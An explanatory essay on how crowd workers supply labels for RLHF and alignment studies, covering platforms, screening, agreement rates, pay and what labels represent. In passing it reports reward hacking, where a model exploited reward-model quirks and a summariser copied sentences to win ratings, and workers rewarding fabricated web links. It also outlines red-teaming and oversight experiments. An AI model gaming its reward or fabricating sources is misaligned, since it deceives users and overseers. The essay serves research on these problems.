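# Crowd Workers as Stand-ins for Human Judgement in AI Alignment Experiments

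## Crowd work in alignment research and what the answers stand for

Crowd work is paid work that a company or researcher splits into small tasks and offers online to many people. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, buy it because they need tens of thousands of human judgements, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a reply could hurt someone, or which side of an argument is right. A label is one worker's recorded judgement on one item. Names for the people who supply labels include crowd workers, annotators, labellers and raters.

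Published claims usually cover more people than those who supplied the labels. Researchers may pay a few hundred people to compare replies and then report what "humans" prefer, or a developer may train a chatbot on such comparisons and describe it as aligned with human values. Every such claim has a target population, the people whose judgement it is supposed to measure. These might be the chatbot's users, the general public, medical experts or the system's own designers. A label that is good evidence of what the designers want can be worthless as evidence of what the public wants.

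### Where the workers come from

For much of the past two decades, the standard source of crowd workers was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Employers, called "requesters" on the platform, posted batches of small tasks for workers to pick up. Each task paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though the company has not said how many were still active.

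Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk's "pay-per-task model" as a way to cut labour costs. Requesters paid only for work they accepted. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the platform who became an organiser, lists mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions by faulty algorithms among the problems workers faced. These conditions give workers good reason to hurry and to guess which answer the requester wants. Both are a problem in any study, but especially when the study seeks the worker's own opinion.

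Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, announced the end on 25 August and shut the platform permanently on 30 September. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services through which developers had ordered labels and human review. Researchers can therefore no longer rerun an old Mechanical Turk experiment on the pool of workers it used. They may still be able to reach some of the same people, since an organiser told reporters that many had already moved to rival platforms.

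Prolific works more like a research panel, where people sign up to take part in studies and researchers draw participants from that list. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what personal information an AI assistant should pass on, is typical. It used 599 Prolific workers living in more than 20 countries, paid them £10 an hour, and allowed each to judge only six items so that no single person's taste could dominate. Without such a cap, a small group of regular workers can supply most of a dataset.

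The AI company Anthropic collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, a marketplace where clients can hire freelancers by the hour. The company found it easier to encourage careful, high-quality conversations on Upwork, because workers paid by the hour aren't penalized for taking their time. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

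When a laboratory orders data from a managed supplier such as Scale AI or Surge AI, the supplier recruits the workers, instructs them and checks the results. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows one worker at Mercor, a newer supplier that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Her managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained what the project was for. Workers at the top of this market now earn professional fees. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. A lawyer on such a contract and a person doing tasks on a phone for cents both produce "human feedback", so if a paper uses the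 phrase without naming the source of its labour, readers can't tell which kind of worker supplied it.

### What the workers do

The most common task is the preference comparison, in which a worker sees two model responses and picks the better one by some criterion. The criterion may be as loose as "more helpful", or it may be narrow, as in *PrivacyAlign*. Workers in that study first marked whether each response leaked private details or left out necessary ones, then chose between the two and explained why. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the responses and could revise their answers. The researchers hid the comparison until then so that it would not influence the first judgement, but the labels they kept were the ones workers settled on after reading it.

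In harm rating tasks, workers judge one response at a time, either as harmful or not, or on a scale of harmfulness. Other rating tasks have them judge what the right behaviour would be. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people per scenario choose the preferable of two actions, with a neutral option, and collected about 23,000 choices as a "human ground truth" to compare language models against.

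In red-teaming, workers try to provoke a model into bad output. Bai and colleagues asked workers to get the model to help with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, or to use toxic language. At each turn, workers were told to choose the *more* harmful of two replies so that the conversation kept getting worse. *Locating Risk* (2025) groups red-teaming with content moderation and other safety labelling as work that exposes people to distressing material. Bai and colleagues warned their workers of this and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

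The fourth job, judging arguments made by AI systems, is rarer and mostly done in research. For instance, two models defend opposite answers in a debate, and workers say which answer they believe. The first three jobs are routine at the large developers. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces an excerpt from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document published alongside the model. The excerpt says that workers on Anthropic's partner platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

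### From a label to a trained model

Many of these labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, and at that stage it will reproduce abuse or bad advice as readily as anything else in the corpus. RLHF uses human judgements to change which outputs the model tends to produce. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps.

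1. Workers compare or rank outputs. In Anthropic's 2022 project each worker chatted with the model, saw two candidate replies at every turn and chose one. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest marking and gave all the others equal weight.
2. If several workers judged the same outputs, the developers combine their answers, for example by majority. Where each worker chooses within a conversation of their own, there is normally one label per comparison and nothing to combine yet.
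3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any response, so that its scores predict the workers' choices.
4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No worker reads most of these responses.

A short formula connects scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is

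$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. If 73 out of 100 workers choose A, a lead of about one point for A fits best, but the scores don't show why the other 27 chose B. They may have made a mistake, understood the question differently, or objected to A on principle.

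Bai and colleagues tested how long the scores stay meaningful as a language model is trained to raise them. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the language model against one and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores were similar up to roughly 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of that reward model. Even below that point, the scores predict what users will like only, in their words, "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Newer methods such as direct preference optimization train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but still depend on the workers' judgements.

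In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the method: that each worker has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of workers who disagree recovers a true signal. Most research on the method is about how to combine answers. They argue that researchers should first check whether the answers are preferences, since no way of combining them helps if they aren't. They allow that all three assumptions probably hold for many ordinary comparisons, where one response is plainly better, but doubt that they hold for value-laden ones, such as those involving harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

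### Three roles for a worker

Even when a preference is firm and well measured, the developer needs a reason to act on it. Coyne argues that the reason depends on which of three roles the worker is playing, and that papers seldom make the role clear.

Under *extension*, the worker applies the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, the worker tells the designers something they do not know, either a fact or a community's views. Under *authority*, the worker helps to decide, as a member of a group that represents the population. Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, whereas authority gives them a reason to act even if they disagree.

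In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that she uses insulin for diabetes and wants to lose weight before a wedding. The chatbot replies with a cheerful five-day fasting plan. Six of the ten workers who rate the reply call it harmful. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to this rating task.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
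| Selection | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Doctors and pharmacists | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of local opinion | A random, representative sample |
| Instructions | "Does this reply break our policy on medical advice?" | "Given what you know, could this plan injure her?" | "Would most people find this reply harmful?" | "Should the assistant be able to give this reply?" |
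| Validation | Match with the designers' own answers; agreement among workers | Agreement among workers | Neither test fits | Neither test fits |
| Aggregation: six of ten say "harmful" | Harmful; the other four made errors | Probably harmful | About 60% of people find it harmful | A vote, under a counting rule that needs a moral defence |

Agreement among workers is a sensible check only when a question has one right answer. If the aim is to learn how a community divides over the fasting plan, disagreement within the panel is part of the result, and removing the dissenters falsifies it. Gold labels, which here are the designers' own answers fixed in advance, are unsuitable for the same reason.

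The verdict "probably harmful" in the facts column is based on Condorcet's argument about majorities. If nine workers each have a 70% chance of being right, and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, as may well happen when laypeople judge a drug risk, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and adding more workers makes the majority less accurate. For community views, the problem is having too few raters. In a dataset with ten raters per item, six raters giving the same answer is compatible with anywhere from about 31% to 83% of the population holding that view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that capturing a representative spread of opinion on a single item takes dozens if not hundreds of raters from the right population.

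Röttger and colleagues drew a related distinction five years before Coyne. Descriptive labelling invites workers' own beliefs, while prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Workers who had to say whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Workers with detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech agreed 93.7% of the time. A control group, which had to say whether posts met "the criteria for hate speech" but received only a short definition, agreed 72.5% of the time. Asking about "the criteria" was evidently not enough to make people apply an official standard. Without detailed guidelines, they seem to have fallen back on their own views.

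Authority is the hardest of the three roles to reconcile with how crowd work operates. Coyne concedes that a single worker has none, but argues that a group could acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Coyne admits that designers seldom agree to this explicitly. Coyne answers the objection that workers are accountable to the people who hire them by pointing out that governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. This comparison makes crowd workers seem more independent than they are, because an agency has some protection against the government that set it up, whereas a Mechanical Turk requester could refuse to pay for an answer. A developer who wanted a real "mini-legislature", Coyne's term, would first have to give up that power.

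### How the landmark papers used their workers

Coyne finds all three roles in the best-known RLHF papers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an explicit case of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they favoured workers whose answers matched their own. Two earlier OpenAI papers, from 2019 and 2020, also defined good output by the researchers' judgement.

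Coyne gives two examples of answers used as evidence. Bai and colleagues chose workers for the quality of their conversations and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. In a 2022 DeepMind paper, researchers asked workers whether replies broke particular rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Neither example fits very well. DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, so a worker who applied them was arguably extending the designers' judgement. Bai and colleagues neither picked experts on harm nor sampled a population, so it is hard to say what their workers' answers were evidence about. Coyne also gives two examples of answers treated as authority. One is "jury learning", a 2022 method that models each worker separately and requires the developer to choose whose views count and in what proportion. The other is a 2024 method that gives priority to the groups a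 model serves worst.

Some of these roles can be combined. Designers may want to follow the community's view of harm, in which case extension amounts to evidence about that view. Juries are a precedent for combining evidence with authority, since people have reason to respect a verdict both because juries tend to get at the truth and because of how courts select them. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because a panel whose members keep their places by agreeing with the designers has no independent standing.

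Coyne names three things that go wrong when developers mix roles carelessly. One is *self-defeat*, where parts of a pipeline work against each other. For example, a pipeline might seek community standards on the fasting plan and then drop every worker who disagrees with the company. Coyne's real examples are milder. In one, Bai and colleagues kept a Slack channel with their workers, which Coyne thinks let the researchers' opinions on hard cases influence the labels. This is weak evidence of a fault, because when describing how they set up the channel, Bai and colleagues say it was for ensuring fair pay and reporting problems.

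*Fragmentation* follows from vague instructions. If researchers ask ten people only whether the fasting plan is "harmful", a few may think of company policy, a few of medicine and the rest of what their neighbours would say. Six votes out of ten then don't measure any one judgement. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why workers in RLHF studies so often disagree. The low agreement in Röttger's control group, which was given a short definition, fits this conjecture.

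*Misattribution* is a public matter. If a company says its model reflects the judgement of experts or of the public, but its staff quietly make the final decisions, the company appears to share responsibility for the model's harms even though nearly all of that responsibility is still its own.

Coyne proposes breaking "harmlessness" and "helpfulness" into narrower questions and putting them to different groups. Questions of tone can go to people who imitate the designers, medical accuracy to people with medical knowledge, offensiveness to a sample of the community, and politically contested refusals to a representative body. A pharmacist would judge the danger of the fasting plan, and perhaps a public panel would judge whether an assistant should give diet plans at all. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight each answer should get when they conflict. Coyne replies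 that this decision is already made by default whenever existing systems combine everything into one score.

### The worker as a specimen

In all three of Coyne's roles, the designers treat the worker's answer as a reason, whether as an echo of their own view, as testimony or as a vote. Research on scalable oversight studies methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. It gives workers a fourth role, as examples of supervisors who know less than the system they supervise. The researchers already have the right answer, usually from experts, and test whether a person without that knowledge can reach it with the help provided. Debate experiments rely on this role, as do "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model and experts check the outcome.

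The design choices change again. For the fasting plan, researchers would recruit people who do *not* know that going without food while on insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. They would ask these workers to work out whether the plan is safe, give half of them an AI-written critique of it, and compare how many in each half spot the danger. A pharmacist, the ideal rater for evidence about facts, would not be suitable because they would already know the danger. The usual quality control would not work either, because removing workers who give wrong answers also removes the mistakes the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers would still need to filter out people who never read the plan, since their wrong answers look the same as those of people who read it carefully and were fooled, and only the latter are informative about oversight. Test items that any careful reader gets right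 can separate the two. The result is the error rate among workers with and without the critique. A majority vote would instead measure how well a committee supervises, rather than one person.

Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk", even though the instructions told them to reward only honest replies. These labels are faulty as training data because they reward fabrication, but they are informative about human judgement because they show people accepting a false claim they could easily have checked. They are weak evidence, however, because Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking and did not report how often this happened. People with time and a reason to check might do far better.

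### Reliability, validity and representativeness

Whatever role crowd workers play in a study, their labels can fall short on reliability, validity or representativeness separately. Labels are reliable to the degree that repeated measurement, by the same or different workers, gives the same result. They are valid to the degree that they measure what they are meant to measure in the study, and representative to the degree that the workers' judgements match those of the target population.

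The fasting plan can illustrate how each of them could fail on its own. Suppose a study is meant to estimate the average harm rating, from 0 to 100, that a country's adults would give the reply after reading it carefully, and the true average is 60.

If the workers are a fair cross-section of adults and understand the question but answer erratically, only reliability fails. The same woman might answer 40 on Monday and 80 on Friday. If these errors are typically about 20 points and cancel out on average, the mean of four labels is typically off by about 10 points and the mean of a hundred by about 2. The large study therefore comes out close to 60, even though any single label is nearly useless.

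Suppose instead that the workers are a fair cross-section of the country and repeat their own ratings almost exactly, but take "harmful" to mean "rude", as nearly everyone else in the country would if asked the same question. The reply is friendly, so they rate it 15. The ratings are consistent and represent the right population, but they aren't valid, because they measure rudeness instead of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point with "helpful", which one worker may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. A worker who always reads it as "informative" will still pass any test of consistency.

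Representativeness is the only problem if the workers answer consistently and understand the question but are all under 35. If people that age give the reply 40 on average, older adults give it 80, and each group is half of the adult population, the study's result of 40 is correct for the young but 20 points too low for the country. How much this matters depends on the workers' role. The error invalidates a claim about community views and any claim to authority, but it doesn't matter to designers who want their own policy applied, provided the young workers apply it as the designers would.

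Buying more labels reduces only the error from erratic workers. Ten thousand ratings from people who read "harmful" as "rude" would still average 15, and ten thousand from people under 35 would still average 40, though with a very small margin of error. The researchers could detect the misreading only by asking workers what they took "harmful" to mean, and the effect of leaving out older adults only by collecting ratings from some of them.

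## Recruiting, screening and paying the workers

Dataset makers decide at several stages whose judgements to include. They pick a platform, test applicants, train the ones who pass, drop some along the way, and pay by a method that may lead a few people to do most of the work. Readers who learn only how many comparisons a project collected can't see these decisions.

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback. Almost all the studies of large models collected feedback from crowd workers, mostly through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI or Surge AI. In at least 13 papers, the authors also did part of the work themselves. In one, two authors supplied the feedback and two others judged the results.

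### How five landmark projects chose their workers

Early arrangements were informal. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, at three to five seconds each. An author labelled the clips for two of the robot tasks because time was short. The researchers could work this informally because every task in the main experiments had a true score, which they hid from the program during training and used afterwards to measure its performance. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming, when fitting the reward model, that a worker answers at random 10% of the time. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked as well as simulated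 error-free ones or slightly worse. The researchers suggest worker error, inconsistency between contractors on the same run and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons for the shortfall.

Text has no true score to check against. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked workers to pick the best of four story continuations or four summaries, and left quality control to Scale AI. Scale taught the task to a few trusted workers and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the work of a larger group of freelancers, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 items. A researcher and a worker chose the same option 44% of the time for cheerful story continuations and 38% for summaries, when random choice would give 25%. Two researchers agreed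 with each other 62% and 61% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% for researchers and workers, but in its appendix those are the rates at which workers agreed with one another.)

The trained model had learned to copy whole sentences into its summaries, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Workers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some workers were checking whether a summary matched the source word for word, which is a quick way to confirm its accuracy. They admit that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior".

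OpenAI ran the process itself for the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It hired workers through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge and paid them by the hour. New workers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some items they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the main work, the researchers held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and they fired the lowest performers. On the comparisons that the researchers had labelled most heavily, workers agreed with them 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

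InstructGPT had to handle a much wider range of requests, some of them offensive. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a four-part test. Applicants flagged sensitive material and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the answers matched their own. Applicants also replied to delicate requests, and the researchers marked the replies out of seven. Finally, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about. The researchers then used their judgement to choose whom to hire, with rough cutoffs of 75% agreement and a mark of six.

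In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well, and that writing would be easier to spot-check than labels. They opened the task to US-based Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, after informal spot-checks suggested that the general and international pools produced worse data. The researchers read the conversations of the roughly 20 most prolific workers and picked their favourites. These workers and recruits from Upwork formed a group of about 30 who received the priority tasks. The researchers banned a few people for very poor work, but did not select anyone based on agreement. When they later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 items, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time.

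| Study | Workers | Selection and training | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors; an author on two tasks | One or two sentences of instructions | Checked against true scores instead |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers managed by Scale | Hidden test items built by trusted workers | 44% and 38% (chance 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge; 21 answered a survey | Paid training; kept for speed and agreement | 77% (chance 50%) |
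| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40, from Upwork and Scale | Four-part test, partly on agreement | Rough cutoff of 75% at entry |
| Bai and colleagues | About 30 regulars and a larger pool, from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Spot-checks of writing | About 63% (chance 50%) |

### Agreement that the screening produces

Stiennon and colleagues kept workers partly because the workers agreed with them, and their 77% comes from those workers. The last column is therefore not a reliable ranking of data quality, even though the figure for Bai and colleagues is much lower.

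Suppose half of all applicants share the researchers' taste for cautious replies and agree with them on 85% of comparisons, while the other half prefer frank replies and agree on 55%. Average agreement is 70%. If the researchers accept only applicants who agree with them on at least 75% of a long enough test, they remove nearly all of the frank half, and the remaining workers agree with them about 85% of the time. If the researchers had preferred frank replies, the same cutoff would have removed the cautious half and agreement would still have been about 85%. So the figure can't be evidence that anyone outside the team shares its taste.

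The circularity is only partial, though, because on fresh items the 85% still measures how dependably the remaining workers apply the researchers' standard. That is the right thing to measure for designers who want workers to extend the designers' own judgement, as InstructGPT's designers said they did. The items need to be fresh because some applicants pass a short test by luck. An applicant who agrees with the researchers on 70% of items in the long run has a 42% chance of matching them on at least 15 out of 20.

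Training and discussion raise agreement as well. Researchers on the summary project agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed them. Workers have a similar discussion when they get feedback on their answers and can call the researchers about hard cases. They may be learning to see real faults in a summary or learning what the researchers like, and the agreement rate goes up either way.

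Unusually, Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of workers for InstructGPT from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These workers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the lower figure came from the group selected for agreement with researchers. If that selection had made workers think alike, the screened group should have had the higher figure. The test's other parts, which favoured alertness to offence against different groups, may have brought in people with more varied reactions. The unscreened workers also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 by similar margins, which is good evidence that the main result did not depend on the particular people who supplied the training data. It is weaker evidence about the public, since both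 groups came from the same two suppliers and a survey of the labellers found that most were under 35.

Bai and colleagues' 63% avoids this circularity because they chose workers for their writing. It is therefore a fairer estimate of how far capable workers share the researchers' views without prompting, though still a rough one. The researchers called the agreement "poor", but they suspected that the sample was poor too, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate at predicting workers' choices on it than on the full test set. Choosing between two replies in an open conversation may also be harder than choosing between two summaries, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 63% and 77% to the screening.

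It is unclear how much low agreement matters for training. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the workers who agreed with them least, and their reward model did not improve. Discarding labels that workers had marked with low confidence made it worse. A label that is right only somewhat more often than chance still carries some information, so discarding it does some harm. Bai and colleagues trained a model that their workers strongly preferred to its predecessors, but the judges came from the same workforce as the trainers, so this result can't show whether the researchers or the workers had the better judgement.

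### A few people, most of the labels

Screening decides who may work, but not how much each person does, and the second can shrink a crowd considerably. A simple measure is the effective number of workers. If worker $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the labels, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If a hundred people do equal amounts, the effective number is 100. If one of them does nearly everything, it is close to 1.

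In Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. If they contributed equally, each supplied 4%, and their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. Even if the other 20% of the data came from so many people that their squared shares added almost nothing, the effective number of workers would be at most 1/0.032, or about 31. Any inequality among the 20 lowers that number. If one of them had supplied 20% of all the data and the other 19 had split 60% equally, it would fall to about 17. More than a hundred people from the larger pool answered the project's demographic survey, so a headcount would be quite misleading.

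The labels for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, were even more concentrated among a few workers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used 56 contractors, ten from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, and the top five supplied about half of the data. The effective number of contractors is highest if the top five contributed equally and the other 51 did too. The squared shares would then sum to 0.050 for the top five and about 0.005 for the rest, so the effective number is at most about 18.

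These numbers limit how well the labels can represent even the pool that the workers came from. If people in the pool typically differ by 10 percentage points from the average in how often they favour the longer of two answers, then with an effective 18 workers the dataset's overall rate will typically be off by about 2.3 points because of who happened to do the work. More comparisons from the same people won't reduce that error. An error of that size is tolerable for many purposes, but a strong quirk in a single prolific worker is more worrying. Each of WebGPT's top five workers supplied about a tenth of the data on average, so if one of them always rewarded long lists of references, about a tenth of the labels would train the model to produce them.

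Researchers have reasons to accept a small group of regular workers. Regulars know the task and report faults, and training 20 people is more practical than training 2,000. A cap like the one in *PrivacyAlign*, where each person judged six items, loses that experience but could bring the effective number of workers close to the actual 599. A cap makes more sense when workers give evidence about a community's views, and a small trained team when they apply the designers' own policy.

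### Gold questions, attention checks and speed limits

Screening continues during the work, most often through gold questions, which are items with a gold label hidden among the ordinary ones. They catch people who are guessing or have misunderstood the instructions, but work less well when workers can recognise them. Scale's test items for the 2019 project came from the original, untrained model, and as training changed the model's style, the test items stopped looking like the rest. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. In an earlier version of the task, workers gave ratings from 1 to 10, and Ziegler and colleagues realised that if most of the correct answers were 7 or 8, workers could pass the filter with simple strategies.

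Gold questions wrongly remove some workers who hold a defensible minority view. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had workers rate one another's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies gets harder as a conversation becomes more sophisticated. A cutoff on that score would have removed some of the workers whose conversations the researchers most wanted.

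Researchers can also give the same item to several workers and look for outliers, which doesn't require a known correct answer. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a project on AI-written criticism of answers, OpenAI generally gave 5% of its tasks to ten workers. However, an outlier may be the only worker who read carefully, and researchers need to correct raw agreement rates for chance before comparing them across tasks.

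Attention checks are cruder questions, which anyone who reads them will get right. *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, a comparison of recruitment platforms, used five. Participants had to recall a colour named in the consent form, leave a text box empty, select "strongly agree" when told to, work out 3 × 4, and report any colour blindness from a list that included a made-up type. According to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, earlier research found that people who fail such checks are also more likely to rush through a survey.

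Attention checks also remove people who were paying attention. One check in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) failed anyone who did not "strongly agree" that their own effort was good enough. The paper concedes that this may have caught people who were merely hard on themselves. If it had allowed everyone one failed check, only 26 of its 564 participants would have counted as inattentive. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which compared language models with people at working out what characters in a story think about one another's thoughts, used no attention checks. It cites findings that some people fail them on purpose because they resent being controlled, and that the checks leave too few young and less educated people in the sample. Its survey company instead removed gibberish and machine-generated answers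 to an open question. That deals with a different problem, because an attention check can't show that a person rather than a machine answered it.

*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* provides the most direct evidence on whom these checks exclude. It compared 919 participants who met every criterion with 33 who were excluded because they needed many attempts at simple multiple-choice checks. The two groups differed significantly on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), impulsivity and self-control. The checks may screen out people with certain traits, but the excluded group is small and careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who ticks boxes at random on an anxiety questionnaire ends up with a middling score, which is high compared with those of a mostly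 calm sample. If the checks do screen out anxious people, that would matter a great deal for a study of harm ratings, since anxious people may well find different things harmful.

A third method is to limit how quickly or slowly people work. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than a minute and a half to read two 200-word replies, so they can't have read both in full if they choose after ten seconds. The limit has to suit the item. Christiano and colleagues' workers took three to five seconds and were following instructions, because the clips lasted only one or two. A minimum time can also exclude fast readers and people who have seen hundreds of similar items. Stiennon and colleagues instead required a minimum speed, which keeps costs down but can exclude slow, careful readers and people working in a second language.

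Bonuses for matching gold labels, like the threat of failing gold questions, give workers a reason to predict what the researchers would say. This helps when workers are meant to extend the researchers' judgements to more data, but it spoils a study of the workers' own opinions. Bai and colleagues instead used bonuses to compensate Mechanical Turk workers who had run into technical faults and would otherwise have lost paid time.

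The right way to screen workers depends on what the labels are for, and in a debate experiment a test of subject knowledge would select the wrong judges.

### Pay, time and shortcuts

About half of Bai and colleagues' regular workers came from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, which allows a comparison of pay schemes. The researchers attribute the Mechanical Turk workers' much larger output partly to their choosing to do more tasks and partly to a pay structure that "incentivized quicker conversations". Different sorts of people use the two platforms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay, and the researchers did not report whether the faster labels were worse.

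Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, summarise earlier research in which pay affected both the quantity and the quality of people's contributions. They also cite a finding that a suitable time limit can make people judge faster without lowering quality. That seems to conflict with the case of the workers who rewarded copied sentences, a shortcut that saved time but misled the model. A likely explanation is that speed does little harm when quick and careful judgements usually agree, as with a two-second clip of a robot falling over. They often differ for a summary of a long article, and a worker on a fixed fee earns less per hour by taking the time to check it.

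Nakano and colleagues used a more careful process. They hired contractors who had passed a paid trial of a few hours, and paid them by the hour. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The full procedure had contractors rate the sources behind each answer and mark how well those sources supported every claim before making an overall choice, but most of these steps were optional in 90% of comparisons. Researchers and contractors agreed on 74% of comparisons, counting half an agreement when one was neutral and the other had a preference. This rate was no higher than on the summary project. The questions were probably harder, so the extra care may have kept agreement from falling, but nobody ran the same comparisons with and without it.

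The WebGPT team also surveyed its contractors, and one question asked whether they had come up with any shortcuts. This is an easy way to discover habits like checking for copied text, provided that workers don't expect to lose the job for answering. Most respondents said the pay was fair and that they had enjoyed the work, while a significant minority found it repetitive. InstructGPT's labellers gave similar answers. Both results are somewhat biased in the projects' favour, because the WebGPT survey went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, and only 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 labellers replied.

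Researchers can also lower workers' hourly pay by accident. One version of Anthropic's model took longer to reply because it wrote several responses and kept the best, so workers on a fixed fee per task earned less per hour. Workers pointed this out and the researchers raised the fee. Ziegler and colleagues would have had more trouble noticing such a problem, because they worked with freelancers through Scale, which did not show customers the details of its quality control.

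### Specialists, secrecy and what papers report

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. A lawyer paid the $400 an hour that recruiters were offering in 2026, and taking ten minutes per comparison as the WebGPT contractors did, would cost about $67 per comparison, some 9,000 times as much. The gap partly reflects a change in the task, because ordinary workers who can see whether a robot has fallen over can't judge whether a model's legal argument would survive in court.

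The move towards specialists started before the current market for professionals. WebGPT's contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree, which Nakano and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the work. Mercor's headcount and a top rate of pay don't show what share of all labels specialists now provide, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 still lists choosing between responses among its workers' tasks. A reasonable guess is that the two kinds of work now coexist, with specialists concentrated on tasks where an ordinary worker could not tell a right answer from a wrong one.

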